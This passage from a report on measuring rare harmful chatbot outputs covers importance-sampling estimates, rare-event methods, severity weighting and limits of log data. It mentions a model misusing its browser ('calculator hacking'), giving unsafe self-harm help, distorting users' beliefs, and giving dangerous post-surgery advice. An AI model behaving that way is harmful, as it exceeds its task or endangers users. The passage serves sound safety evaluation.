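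The method assumes that future messages will come from the same mix as the test messages, and that the trend continues beyond the data. Most of the tests used AI-written messages meant to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical or biological substances, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the questions people ask every day. Jones and colleagues suggest using past conversations as test messages, which would bring the tests closer to ordinary use.

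Another approach is to make harmful replies more common on purpose and then correct for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal calculations to make an unsafe version. They collect replies from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

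For example, suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers in half of 1,000 attempts, and the original is 10,000 times less likely to write each of those answers. The original's estimated risk is then 0.5 / 10,000, or 5 in 100,000. Getting one harmful answer by asking the original directly would take about 20,000 attempts on average.

In tests on small open models, the method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It could estimate a risk of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. It also requires a reliable judge of harm and an unsafe version of the model that can produce every harmful reply the original could.

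Williams and colleagues propose stratified sampling that would oversample risky conversations, whereas Angell and colleagues oversample harmful replies to a fixed question. Angell and colleagues' method therefore gives the risk for each question, and an everyday rate would also require knowing how often people ask it. Two people who want to know the same thing can face very different risks depending on how they word the question. When the model Phi-4 was asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, its estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 5 in a trillion. For "ways to belittle someone based on their gender", the riskiest of 25 rewordings, it was about 1 in 670. None of the rewordings was written to trick the model.

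Methods for estimating rare events can also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some often estimated exactly zero because they never found an input that triggered the output. Another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the comparison penalised underestimates. A company deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer an estimate that is too high, since wrongly estimating zero would be more dangerous than overestimating the risk.

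### Severity, and whether anyone was harmed

In GPT-5.4's replies, calculator hacking, a misuse of the browser, was almost ten times as common as unsafe help with self-harm. Most people would still consider the unsafe help more serious, because a single reply about suicide methods could contribute to a death, while a user who gets the right sum has lost very little. Adding up the rates for all types of failure would hide this difference. The total could fall because a model stopped misusing its browser, even if it had become more dangerous to people in crisis.

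A fairer comparison would multiply each failure's frequency by the chance that it leads to harm and by how serious that harm would be. Only the frequency has been measured with any precision. The logs are equally consistent with one in 10,000 of the 92,500 daily replies leading to a serious injury, which would mean about nine injuries a day, and with one in a million, which would mean about one every eleven days.

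Logs show what the chatbot wrote and, at most, what the user typed next. The user may have been a novelist, a worried parent or someone testing the chatbot, and may have ignored the answer. Someone who was later hurt might have been hurt even without the chatbot's answer. Williams and colleagues graded replies without following what happened to users, so their rates measure exposure to bad replies, not injuries. The Stanford logs have the opposite limitation, because the researchers chose people who had reportedly been harmed.

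Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations comes closest to connecting potential harm with actual effects on users. For every ten conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, they found about one with signs that a user had acted on a false belief. The true ratio could be higher, since some consequences never appear in the logs.

People can also be harmed when no reply is flagged. For example, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to a user who had had intestinal surgery, which could have harmed them.
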